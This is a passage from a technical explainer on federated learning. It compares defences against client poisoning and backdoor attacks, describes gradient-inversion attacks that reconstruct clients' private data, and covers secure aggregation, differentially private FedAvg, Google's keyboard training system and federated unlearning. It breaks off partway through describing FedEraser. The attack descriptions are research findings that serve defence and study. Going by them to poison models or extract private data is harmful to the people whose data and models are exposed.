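Local steps don't help every defence. Khan and colleagues also tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. They designed an attack that keeps its updates close to the prediction. On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, FLDetector caught all of the attackers under FedSGD, but also removed 37% of the honest clients. Under FedAvg, it missed two thirds of the attackers and removed 23% of the honest clients. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it missed every attacker under FedAvg, whether they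 made up 5% or 20% of the clients.

### What FLPoison found

Separate studies use different networks, attacks and data splits, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison to test attacks and defences in one framework. They combined 15 attacks with 17 defences on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with IID and non-IID clients, and with both FedSGD and FedOpt at a server rate of 1, which makes 2,040 settings. They also ran the plain mean as a baseline. All clients take part in every round, and the server weights them equally.

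Whether a defence beat the plain mean often depended on the choice of algorithm. The table shows percentage accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, averaged over the eight model-poisoning attacks. DnC looks for the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the clients whose updates lie furthest along it.

| Server's rule | FedSGD | Several local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Krum | 43.9 | 57.5 |
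| Multi-Krum | 46.0 | 71.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| Median | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| DnC | 52.3 | 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 69.3 | 70.8 |

Eight of the 16 defences that ran in this setting did worse than the plain mean under FedSGD, but nearly all of them beat it once clients took several local steps. Multi-Krum went from five points worse than no defence to 15 points better, and DnC went from about the same as the mean to the best result in the table.

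Part of this gain comes from better training, since even without an attack, the average accuracy across the defences was 63% with FedSGD and around 73% with several local steps. The higher starting point could also help explain why local steps raised accuracy under model poisoning by 16 points on average with non-IID clients but only four with IID clients. The noise calculation doesn't predict that difference because it leaves out everything that makes clients non-IID.

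On MNIST, the plain mean reached 62.4% averaged over all the model-poisoning settings. Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, Bulyan (which combines Krum with trimming), the geometric median and bucketing all scored lower. FLTrust scored highest at 92.0%, followed by DnC at 83.3%. FLTrust has an advantage over the others because its server holds a small clean dataset similar to the clients' data, which a company that keeps data on phones for privacy may not have.

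Several of the attacks were designed to fool distance-based and coordinate-wise rules, which explains some of the poor scores. The number of attackers also matters. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from five to 24 in a separate test with 50 clients, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about 1%. Having 24 attackers among 50 clients is just past the limit of Krum's guarantee.

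The defences ranked differently against backdoors. With the plain mean, data-poisoning attacks succeeded on 58% of the targeted inputs on CIFAR-10. Krum cut this to 9.0% and Multi-Krum to 8.6%, while norm clipping cut it only to 54.5%. In these tests, Krum was therefore a good choice against backdoors but a poor one against model poisoning. FLAME, which groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, was probably the best defence across both categories.

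Zhang and colleagues conclude that several local steps weaken model poisoning but strengthen most data poisoning, because malicious clients have more time to train the backdoor into their models. Their average results support the claim about model poisoning, although ALIE, an attack that hides small shifts within the normal spread of updates, did more damage on IID MNIST with several local steps than with FedSGD. The evidence for the claim about data poisoning is weaker. When the server averaged updates from IID clients without a defense, several local steps raised the backdoor success rate from 78% to 91% on MNIST but lowered it from 72% to 42% on CIFAR-10.

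Researchers mostly test untargeted attacks with FedSGD, where those attacks are strongest, and backdoors with several local steps. A defence that performs well in one group of studies may therefore have faced an easier test than it would in the other.

### The plain mean at realistic scale

Most of the experiments so far have 20 to 100 clients, a large share of them malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that no system in actual use is like this. Attack papers commonly let the attacker control up to 25% of clients, and defence papers up to 50%. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

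Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google, estimated that an attacker could realistically control at most about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Model poisoning, in which the attacker sends arbitrary updates, requires breaking into each device, keeping control of it without being noticed, and keeping up with changes in the app. Someone who could do that to millions of phones would make more money by stealing bank logins. Data poisoning only requires putting false data on the device. The team based these limits on judgements from surveys and discussions among experts rather than on measurements.

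They then attacked the undefended mean at those levels. They trained with FedAvg in the full sense, with two or five local passes per round, and the server sampled 25 or 50 clients out of 1,000 to 34,000. FEMNIST is a set of characters grouped by writer, and Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | All clients honest | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
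| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, and the results section doesn't quite match them. For FEMNIST, the introduction reports losses of two points from false data and ten from false updates, while the results section reports about five and two. In either version, the model remains usable. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the plain mean is highly robust in practice, in contrast to earlier claims that one compromised client can stop it from converging.

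Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion depends on measuring accuracy as the highest value the model reaches in any round. On FEMNIST, the server picks 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections in total. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, it picks one only about 2.5 times in the whole run, or once every 200 rounds on average. But the attacker multiplies the false update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and they note that the model learns nothing more after a single such update.

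The accuracies in the last column mostly show how accurate the model became before the server first picked a compromised client. A server that tests every version of the model and keeps the best one would end up with close to that accuracy. A server that uses the final model would get a useless one in most runs, since the chance of never picking a compromised client is only about 8%. The early proof that one client can control the mean therefore holds even at this scale, but only if the server picks that client.

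Norm clipping, a very simple defence, removes most of the problem. At the realistic attack levels, it limited the loss of accuracy to at most one point on each of the three datasets, as did the multi-Krum rule and the trimmed mean. Norm clipping needs no more computation than the mean, while the other two need much more when thousands of clients report in a round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than five points.

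The strength of data poisoning also depends on how much false data each compromised client trains on, because more data means more local steps and a larger update. With this amount limited to 1,000 times an honest client's data, the attack had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 1% of clients compromised and no defence. A cap on how much data one client may use would add little overhead and probably be sufficient against this kind of attack.

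For hospitals and banks, they tested data poisoning with 50 organisations that all take part in every round, and found no effect on the plain mean. They didn't test model poisoning in this setting, arguing that it's implausible because the organisations have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. That argument is reasonable for deliberate fraud by a partner but less convincing for a hacked hospital, and a single corrupted organisation would be present in every round.

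### Why the StackOverflow test came out differently

Khan and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger dataset, StackOverflow, with the settings that Reddi and colleagues had used for FedAdam. The server sampled 50 clients per round and applied the mean of their updates with Adam, so this was not a test of plain FedAvg. With 20% malicious clients, the Stat-Opt attack did severe damage. With fewer than 5%, it did nothing measurable. (They also give the threshold as 2% in the same discussion.)

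Shejwalkar and colleagues, by contrast, had seen some loss with the plain mean at 0.01%, a share at least 200 times smaller. Khan and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to test on datasets made for federated learning, but the dataset wasn't the only thing that changed between the two experiments.

The attacks probably differed greatly in size. With 2% malicious clients, a sample of 50 contains one attacker on average, and about 63% of rounds contain at least one. If those attackers had sent updates multiplied by $10^{20}$, they would have overwhelmed the honest clients' contributions in most rounds and the model couldn't have learned. Since it learned normally, the false updates must have been closer to ordinary size, in which case 49 honest clients largely outweigh one attacker.

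The Adam step also limits what one bad round can do. Suppose a false update makes the averaged change $\Delta$ in some parameter enormous. Both of Adam's running averages then consist almost entirely of that change, so the parameter moves by about

$$\eta_s\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\approx\eta_s\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,|\Delta|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,\Delta^2}}=\eta_s\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, an Adam server moves the parameter by just $\eta_s$, however large $\Delta$ is, while plain averaging would move it by all of $\Delta$. Such an attack still slows training on an Adam server, because $v$ stays huge for many rounds and keeps later steps tiny, but it doesn't destroy the whole model at once.

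Nobody has run the same attack with both servers on the same data, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. The StackOverflow result shows that a mean with an Adam server can withstand one particular attack by a few percent of clients. It provides little evidence about how plain FedAvg would perform under an attack of unlimited size.

### Does the field need new aggregation rules?

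Fang and colleagues think researchers should strengthen the trimmed mean and the median instead of designing increasingly complicated aggregation rules, many of which fail against newer attacks or require clean data on the server.

FoundationFL adds copies of an update that looks trustworthy before applying an existing aggregation rule. The server first builds two extreme updates, one from the largest value any client sent for each parameter and one from the smallest. It then measures how far each client's update is from the nearer extreme, picks the update with the greatest distance, and adds half as many copies of it as there are clients. Finally, it takes the trimmed mean or the median of the enlarged set.

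With 100 clients and 20 attackers, the server adds 50 copies of the chosen client's update. If that client is honest, attackers make up 13% of the 150 updates instead of 20%. If it's an attacker, they make up 47%, and a trimmed mean that drops 20 values from each end can't remove them all. The server can choose an attacker by mistake. When Fang and colleagues updated the model with the chosen client's update alone, an attack aimed at Krum raised the MNIST error to 91%. With the trimmed mean added, the error stayed at 5%.

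In experiments with six datasets and 12 attacks, FoundationFL's error stayed near the attack-free level in almost all cases. The convergence proofs offer less support because they assume that the loss is strongly convex and that the server creates the extra updates from its own clean dataset, which the actual method doesn't do.

The data split may also have made the main tests easier. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Fang and colleagues sort clients into ten groups, one per class. They send half of each class's images to its own group and the rest to the others. Clients in the same group therefore have very similar data, and all clients hold about the same amount. Khan and colleagues compared this kind of split with a Dirichlet split on Fashion-MNIST, using the trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients. As they made the group split more extreme, accuracy under the Stat-Opt attack fell from 84% to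 75%. Making the Dirichlet split more extreme lowered it from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack brought it down to 51%. Without an attack, accuracy was between 84% and 89% in all these settings, so attack-free runs wouldn't have shown the difference.

Fang and colleagues also tested a harder split, with four digits per client. Under the Trim attack, FoundationFL's error rose to 9% with the trimmed mean and 11% with the median, compared with 6% for the plain mean without an attack. The same two rules without the added updates did far worse, with errors of 42% and 58%. But FoundationFL's errors were close to the 13% of the plain mean under the same attack.

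No independent benchmark has settled the matter. FLPoison doesn't include FoundationFL, and Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic about existing defences, finding that almost none hold up well when clients' data differ.

Fang and colleagues also test what they call a production system, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues for the setup. It has 1,000 clients, with 300 sampled per round, and 20% are malicious. That share is 200 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and 2,000 times their figure for model poisoning. Under the Min-Max attack, the undefended mean reaches 75% error, compared with 5% for FoundationFL. The need for such a defense is less clear at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, where norm clipping was already within a percentage point of the attack-free accuracy.

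## Why do privacy protections favour averaging?

The median, Krum and most other defences against dishonest clients work only if the server has each client's individual update. Clients compute those updates from their private data, and the server's operator can sometimes reconstruct that data from an update.

### What an update reveals

The easiest network to attack is one whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on if it is positive. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for the neuron's weights is that image multiplied by a number $c$, and the gradient for its bias is $c$. For an image with three pixels of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and $c=-0.3$, the client sends $-0.06$, $-0.27$ and $-0.15$ for the weights and $-0.3$ for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients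 by the bias gradient gives the exact pixels.

If several images activate the same neuron, the division gives a blend of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get around this by subtracting each recovered image's contribution from the gradient. That leaves some other neurons with only one unknown image, which the attacker can then recover and subtract in turn. They tested the attack on FedSGD gradients from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random starting parameters. A server that only observed, without tampering with the model, recovered 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7% of 128 and 17.5% of 256. On MNIST digits it recovered only 48% of 64 images and 2% of 128. It recovered unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few others do. With medical records, the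 patients with the rarest conditions could therefore be the most exposed.

This attack works only if the network's first layer is fully connected, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work. For other networks, attackers usually search for the data. They start from random images, compute the gradient those images would produce, and adjust the pixels until that gradient matches what the client sent.

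### Do local steps hide the data?

FedAvg makes the matching harder. After $u$ local steps with learning rate $\eta$, the server sees

$$\Delta_k = -\eta\sum_{\tau=0}^{u-1}\nabla F_k(w^{\tau}),$$

where $w^0$ is the global model and the later $w^\tau$ are models that only the client has seen. (The formula assumes that each step uses all the client's data.) An attack that treats $\Delta_k$ as a single gradient at $w^0$ looks for images that fit the wrong model, and the mismatch grows with $u$.

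Newer attacks approximate the hidden path between the two models the server knows. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, draw a curve between these models and average the gradients at seven points along it. They compared this attack with older ones on small colour photographs from CIFAR-100. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, and higher means a closer copy. The brackets give the equivalent typical pixel error as a share of the full brightness range.

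| How the attack treats the update | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| As one gradient at the global model | 15.0 (18%) | 12.3 (24%) |
| As one gradient at a model between the two known ones | 21.9 (8%) | 18.3 (12%) |
| As an average over seven points on a curve | 26.5 (5%) | 23.2 (7%) |

The picture is recognisable at an error of 5% but little more than a smear at 18%. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, report similar scores of 26.1 and 23.9 for their own attack. When they varied the number of local steps from 5 to 250, the copies were best at 25 steps and worsened after that. Adding local steps therefore weakens this kind of attack only gradually.

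These results correct the earlier conclusion of *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) that FedAvg can resist such attacks by itself. The attacks in that paper reached only 10 to 15 decibels on CIFAR-100, but they used the older single-gradient method, sometimes with a simulation of the client's training, and targeted a larger network, ResNet-18. The method and the network probably both contributed to the low scores.

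The newer tests are easier for the attacker in other ways. They use networks with only two convolutional layers, and Xia and colleagues gave each client 50 images, started from random parameters, and assumed that the server knows the labels. Trained models leak less because different images produce more similar gradients. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged reconstruction improbable in realistic settings, even when the client trains on a single image. They assume that the server follows the protocol and has no model of what the clients' data look like.

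Their conclusion covers images, but hospitals often hold data in tables. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient information through such attacks, and the providers did not extend the project. The division attack also works on tables, where it recovered a complete batch of 64 smartphone-sensor records and almost half of a batch of 128.

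A server that breaks the rules can do more, such as insert a layer designed to isolate single examples. In one test in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, this recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size. Clients can detect this change if they look for it. Local training still weakens some of these attacks. In *No More Guessing* (2026), a malicious server attacked a client's 1,024 income records, and the attack became less accurate as the client did more local training.

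### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute FedAvg, not the individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server that sum and nothing else.

Suppose client A holds the number 5 and client B holds 7. They agree on a secret random mask, say 83, and the protocol makes numbers wrap around at a limit, say 100, like a clock. A sends $5+83=88$. B sends $7-83=-76$, which wraps to 24. The server adds the two messages and gets 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 5 and 7. If the mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each message. An 88 from A could hide a 5 with a mask of 83 or a 40 with a mask of 48, so the server learns nothing about A's number from that message alone.

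With more clients, every pair shares a mask. If $m_{kj}$ is the mask that clients $k$ and $j$ share, client $k$ sends

$$y_k = x_k+\sum_{j>k}m_{kj}-\sum_{j<k}m_{jk}.$$

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the total. Updates are long lists of fractions, so clients first round them to integers. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DISAGG* that this rounding barely reduces accuracy if the limit is at least $2^{32}$. Two clients agree on a short secret and each expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers, so they don't have to send each other a mask as long as the model.

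Phones drop out, which would leave some masks uncancelled. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by having each client split its secrets into pieces and give them to the other clients in advance. If a phone drops out, the remaining clients send the server enough pieces to rebuild that phone's masks and subtract them. But if the phone was only slow, the server could then unmask its late message. Each client therefore adds another mask of its own. For any one client, the server may request the pieces of that client's shared masks or of its own mask, and honest clients never reveal both.

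According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol less than doubles the communication and still works if a third of the phones drop out. The number of key exchanges is a bigger problem, because the server has to pass on about $N^2$ messages in a round with $N$ clients. Later versions cut this to about $N\log N$ by pairing each client with only a few others.

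This scheme also works with FedAvg's weights. Each client sends two masked quantities, its number of examples and its update multiplied by that number. In the earlier round with 600, 300 and 100 examples and changes of $+0.20$, $-0.10$ and $-0.50$, the server would learn the totals $120-30-50=40$ and 1,000, and divide the first by the second to get the same 0.04.

A sum can still reveal a client's update. Client A in the example can subtract its own 5 from 12 and learn that B holds 7. Averaging also hides a client poorly if that client has most of the weight. Xia and colleagues mixed one client's update, weighted at 75%, with the average of four others, and their attack still reached 25.1 decibels, only one less than on the update alone. A dishonest server can also send clients different models, chosen so that it can separate their contributions from the sum.

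### Why a median is harder to hide

The masks cancel when the server adds the clients' updates, but they prevent it from comparing individual updates. The masked values 88 and 24 differ by 64, while the true ones differ by 2, so Krum's distances between masked updates would be meaningless. The server can't work out the median from the total either. Nine clients at 1.0 and one at −9 have the same total as ten clients at 0, but the medians are 1 and 0.

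Computing a robust rule privately therefore requires heavier cryptography. Secret sharing, for example, splits each value between two servers, so a 5 might become 83 on one and −78 on the other. Neither piece reveals anything about the value on its own, and each server can add up its pieces without contacting the other. Multiplying or comparing hidden values requires the servers to exchange messages, and Krum needs many of these operations. *PRoVeFL* (2026) measured the traffic with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters. Checking the length of each update took 0.005 GB, regardless of the number of clients. Krum took more than 26 GB with 200 clients, although 200 unprotected updates of that size would fill only about 0.08 GB. FLTrust, which compares each client only with the server's own model, used far less traffic than Krum or the trimmed mean.

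A median can also be computed using only sums. The server sends a threshold, each client returns a masked 1 if its value is below the threshold and a masked 0 otherwise, and the sum is the number of clients below it. For the nine clients at 1.0 and the one at −9, one client is below 0.5 and all ten are below 1.5, so the median is between 0.5 and 1.5. *Giskard* (2026) computes a median through a series of such secure counts. If the server halves the range each time, it needs 16 counts per parameter to find the median to 16 bits, while an average needs one sum.

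### Differentially private FedAvg

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not their total, and the finished model might still reveal whether a particular person's data went into it. Differential privacy limits this. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for clients if, for any two populations $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client and any set $S$ of possible results,

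$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The model that training produces would have been almost as likely without any single client. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes this guarantee stricter, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes $\varepsilon=10$ as a reasonable guarantee and $\varepsilon=1$ as a strong one.

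FedAvg achieves this with two changes. The server, or each client, clips every update to a maximum length $M$, and then someone adds random noise to the sum. With $m$ clients in the round,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1m\left(\sum_{k}\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)}+\xi\right),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\,z^2M^2I).$$

The noise $\xi$ is drawn independently for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation $zM$. Clipping prevents any one client from changing the sum by more than $M$, so noise of that order hides whether that client took part. A larger noise multiplier $z$ gives more privacy, and more rounds use up more of the privacy budget. This form weights every client equally, because a client with a large weight would need more noise to hide it.

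The loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of clients per round, $m$, because the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $zM/m$ per parameter. In a network with $d$ parameters, the total length of the noise is about $zM\sqrt d/m$. For the FedAvg paper's digit network, with 1.66 million parameters and $z=1$, that is 129 times the largest possible average update if ten clients take part, and a fifth of it if 6,500 do. This method can therefore train such a network across thousands of phones, as for a phone keyboard, but not across ten hospitals. Clipping also biases the average against clients with a lot of data or unusual data, because it shrinks the largest updates most.

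The noise in the average also depends on who adds it. If each client added enough to hide its own update from the server, the noise would be $\sqrt m$ times as large as if the server added it, or about 80 times with 6,500 clients. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) note in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that such local methods need little trust but are provably limited in accuracy. With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the sum, where the shares add up to the full amount.

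Clipping for privacy is the same operation as the norm clipping that limited poisoning in earlier tests, and because clients are weighted equally, none can gain influence by misreporting its example count. The privacy guarantee itself adds little formal protection against poisoning, since it allows one client to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to $e^\varepsilon$ (about 100 at $\varepsilon=4.7$) and $q$ cooperating clients to multiply it by up to roughly $e^{q\varepsilon}$.

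Clipping protects the model only if it is enforced. Under secure aggregation, clients clip their own updates, and an attacker who controls the software can skip that step. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that the attacker can then submit any parameters without the server noticing. The server needs cryptographic proof that each hidden update is short enough, which is why *PRoVeFL*'s efficient length check matters more in practice than a private Krum.

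### What Google's keyboard uses now

Gboard trained its next-word models on phones for years, using secure aggregation and differential privacy. By early 2024, all of its more than 30 next-word neural networks had formal differential privacy guarantees, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 at $\delta=10^{-10}$. Outsiders had to trust that Google's servers ran the training as described.

Google has since replaced this design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it, and all the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's memory from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running.

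Before uploading data, the phone checks that a public log lists the software that holds the decryption keys and the exact programs that may use the data. The key software also runs in protected hardware and releases keys only to those programs. The training program then runs differentially private rounds and releases only noised models. The data therefore leave the device, contrary to the original idea of federated learning. In 2024, Google revised its definition of federated learning to emphasise clients' control over their data instead of where the computation happens.

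| | Earlier Gboard system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones upload | Masked model updates | Encrypted training data |
| Google can see | Sums of many updates | Noised models, and which uploads each round used |
| Google can't see | Individual updates | The contents of any upload |
| Outsiders can check | The phone's software, with substantial effort | The phone's software and the published server programs |

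Google can load settings and its own per-user data processing while the program runs. These aren't made public, though auditors can inspect how the program uses them. The guarantee also depends on processors from AMD and Intel, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. An attacker who broke the hardware's protections would find raw data, whereas the old system held only updates.

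The new system makes better use of the privacy budget because the server can plan when to use each phone's data. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of rounds per phone fell from eight to three, and the noise multiplier needed to meet the same privacy target fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

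A live test compared two English models, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model, trained in three weeks, matched the existing one, trained in two months, on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, about a third of the existing model's 0.641. By the standard conversion at $\delta=10^{-10}$, that lowers $\varepsilon$ from about 8.3 to 4.7. Both models were trained with noise for privacy, so the test doesn't measure how much the noise reduces accuracy. The models are small, with at most 10 million parameters.

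Meta's Papaya system takes a middle course, in which phones compute the updates and trusted hardware on the server combines them.

### Hiding updates and checking them

*FORTA* (2025) notes that resisting dishonest clients requires seeing the updates that must be hidden for privacy. Methods that later remove a client's influence by using its stored updates have the same problem.

Methods that combine privacy with robustness to malicious clients differ in how much they reveal and how much overhead they add. Requiring each client to prove that its update's length is within a limit reveals almost nothing and adds little overhead, but it stops only oversized updates. Several schemes use secret sharing to run Krum or Multi-Krum on hidden updates, with overhead similar to what *PRoVeFL* measured, and *FORTA* removes outliers from masked updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous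 Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the harder case in which clients' data differ. Mixing each update with its neighbours helps robust rules in this case, but that step is itself difficult to compute privately. A simpler compromise is to run secure aggregation within random groups and apply a median to the group totals, as in bucketing. Smaller groups make attackers easier to isolate but hide each honest client among fewer others.

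Trusted hardware avoids most of this cryptography. A program inside it can read individual contributions, so it could run any robust rule without revealing them to Google. Google's design should also make model poisoning much harder, because a compromised phone can upload false data but no longer sends its own model update. False data did far less damage than false updates in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, and the program could limit how much data it uses from each phone.

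The mean would still need less noise. Suppose eleven clients send updates clipped to length 1, six at −1 and five at +1. If one client switches from −1 to +1, the median jumps from −1 to +1, while the mean moves only from −0.09 to +0.09. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that, with $m$ clients and updates of length at most $M$, replacing one honest client can move Krum by $2M$ and the median by at least as much, however many clients take part, while the mean moves by at most $2M/m$. Differential privacy has to cover the worst case, so in a round of 6,500 phones, a private median or Krum could need noise thousands of times larger than a private mean, unless the method can rule out such jumps.

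## Why is it hard to remove one client from an averaged model?

Secure aggregation and differential privacy limit what others can learn about a client, but neither lets a client withdraw its data after training. Federated unlearning is the attempt to do this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without the chosen data.

The survey *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requests to remove a whole client, every example of one class across all clients, or selected examples from one client. Most methods target a whole client. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the data would, and approximate if the probabilities are only close. The definitions use probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different models.

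One reason to remove a client is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people who withdraw their consent the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", and California's Consumer Privacy Act includes a similar right. Deleting the records on a phone or in a hospital doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Romandini and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of birds twice, with and without one client. Accuracy on new images was about the same (70.7% and 69.4%), but on that client's own training images it was 99.5% with the client and 68% without.

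The other main reason is poisoning. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that a server needs many updates from a client before it can confidently judge that client malicious, and by then the client has often corrupted the model. The server also doesn't know in which round the attack began, so it may not be able to go back to a clean earlier model.

### Why subtraction fails

Recording what a client sent and subtracting it from the model does not correctly remove that client, as a version of the earlier two-client problem shows. Client A's loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$ and client B's is $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, so the two losses now have the same curvature. The clients have equal weight, the learning rate is 0.5, each client takes one local step per round, and training starts at $w=0$.

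| Round | Model at the start | A's change | B's change | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.25 | +3.75 | 3.75 |

With half the weight, B moved the model by $2.5 + 1.875 = 4.375$. Subtracting that from 3.75 gives −0.625, but if A had trained alone, the model would have stayed at 0, where A's loss is lowest.

The remaining −0.625 is A's reaction to B. A pulled the model back in round 2 only because B had moved it to 2.5 in round 1, so B influenced A's update as well as B's own. Replaying only A's recorded changes at full weight gives −1.25, which is worse. Removing only B's latest contribution gives 1.875, which is still far from 0.

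More training makes the error larger. After ten rounds the model has almost settled, at 4.995, but the two clients' updates still point in opposite directions in every round, so subtracting B's contributions gives −10.0.

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Split Federated Unlearning*, give a general formula for a client's influence. They derive it for a variant in which the server computes part of each client's model, but it holds whenever each round's result depends smoothly on the model that the round started from. Let $\delta_T$ be the difference after $T$ rounds between the model trained with everyone and the model trained without the forgotten client. Then

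$$\delta_T=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}\big)\,b_t .$$

Here $b_t$ is the difference the client makes in round $t$ when the versions with and without it both start from the model trained without it. $A_t$ describes how much of a difference in the starting model survives round $t$. In the example, $b_t$ is always 2.5 and $A_t$ is always 0.5, so the right amount to subtract is $\delta_2 = 0.5\times2.5+2.5=3.75$.

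For a neural network, each $A_t$ is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. It depends on all the clients' data, and $b_t$ depends on models that only a run without the client would have produced. The server therefore can't compute the formula without doing that run, which it is trying to avoid.

### Does the influence fade by itself?

Since $A_t$ is 0.5 in the example, B's influence would halve in every round after B left. If influence also faded this way in neural networks, the server could remove a client's influence by excluding the client and continuing to train. Romandini and colleagues tested this with 500 clients, 20 of whom trained in each of 100 rounds. One client left at round 50.

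When clients held similar data, the model still predicted the departed client's examples better at the end of training than a model that had never seen them. When clients held very different data, this advantage disappeared after a few rounds, probably because the remaining clients' training conflicted with what the model had learned from the departed client. With similar data, there was probably no such conflict. Waiting for further training to remove a client's influence is therefore unreliable, and the server can't easily tell which case applies because it doesn't see the data.

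### The reference is FedAvg run again

Most unlearning studies train the original model with FedAvg. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, chose it as the most widely used federated algorithm, and Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, describe it as typical. An unlearning method starts from a finished model, so it makes sense to test it on the kind people are most likely to have. FedAvg's weighted mean also gives each client a definite share of every round, which the server can record or leave out. A median doesn't, because removing one client can change which of the other clients' values the server uses.

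The reference result is a model trained by the same procedure without the forgotten client. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, write it as

$$w^\star_{\text{retrain}}=\mathcal A\big(\{D_k\}_{k\ \text{retained}};\,\xi\big),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the whole original training algorithm, $D_k$ is client $k$'s data and $\xi$ stands for the random choices, including the starting parameters and the selection of clients. FedAvg is thus the reference only because it trained the original model. If the server had used a trimmed mean, the rerun should use one too.

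A model retrained from scratch without the client can't contain that client's influence. But retraining takes about as long as the original training. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 20 clients, retraining without one of them took 89% to 97% as long as the first run. For a model like the one in Google's keyboard, that means weeks of training for every removal request or batch of requests.

The rerun also needs the other clients to return. Phones go offline, and their owners may no longer want to take part. A server can rerun FedAvg with whoever is available, and the new model will be free of the forgotten client's influence. But it will also lack what the old model learned from clients who have since left without asking to be forgotten.

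### Rebuilding the model from stored updates

FedEraser, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, saves time by reusing the remaining clients' old updates. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals, such as every second round. When a client asks to be forgotten, the server goes back to the starting parameters and works through the stored rounds:

1. In the first stored round, it applies the remaining clients' old updates as they are, because the starting model contained nothing from the forgotten client.
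2. In each later stored round, it sends the rebuilt model to the remaining clients, which train on it briefly and return new updates.
3. It combines each client's old update $U_k$ and new update $\hat U_k$ into a calibrated one,
$$\tilde U_k=\lVert U_k\rVert\,\frac{\hat U_k}{\lVert \hat U_k\rVert},$$
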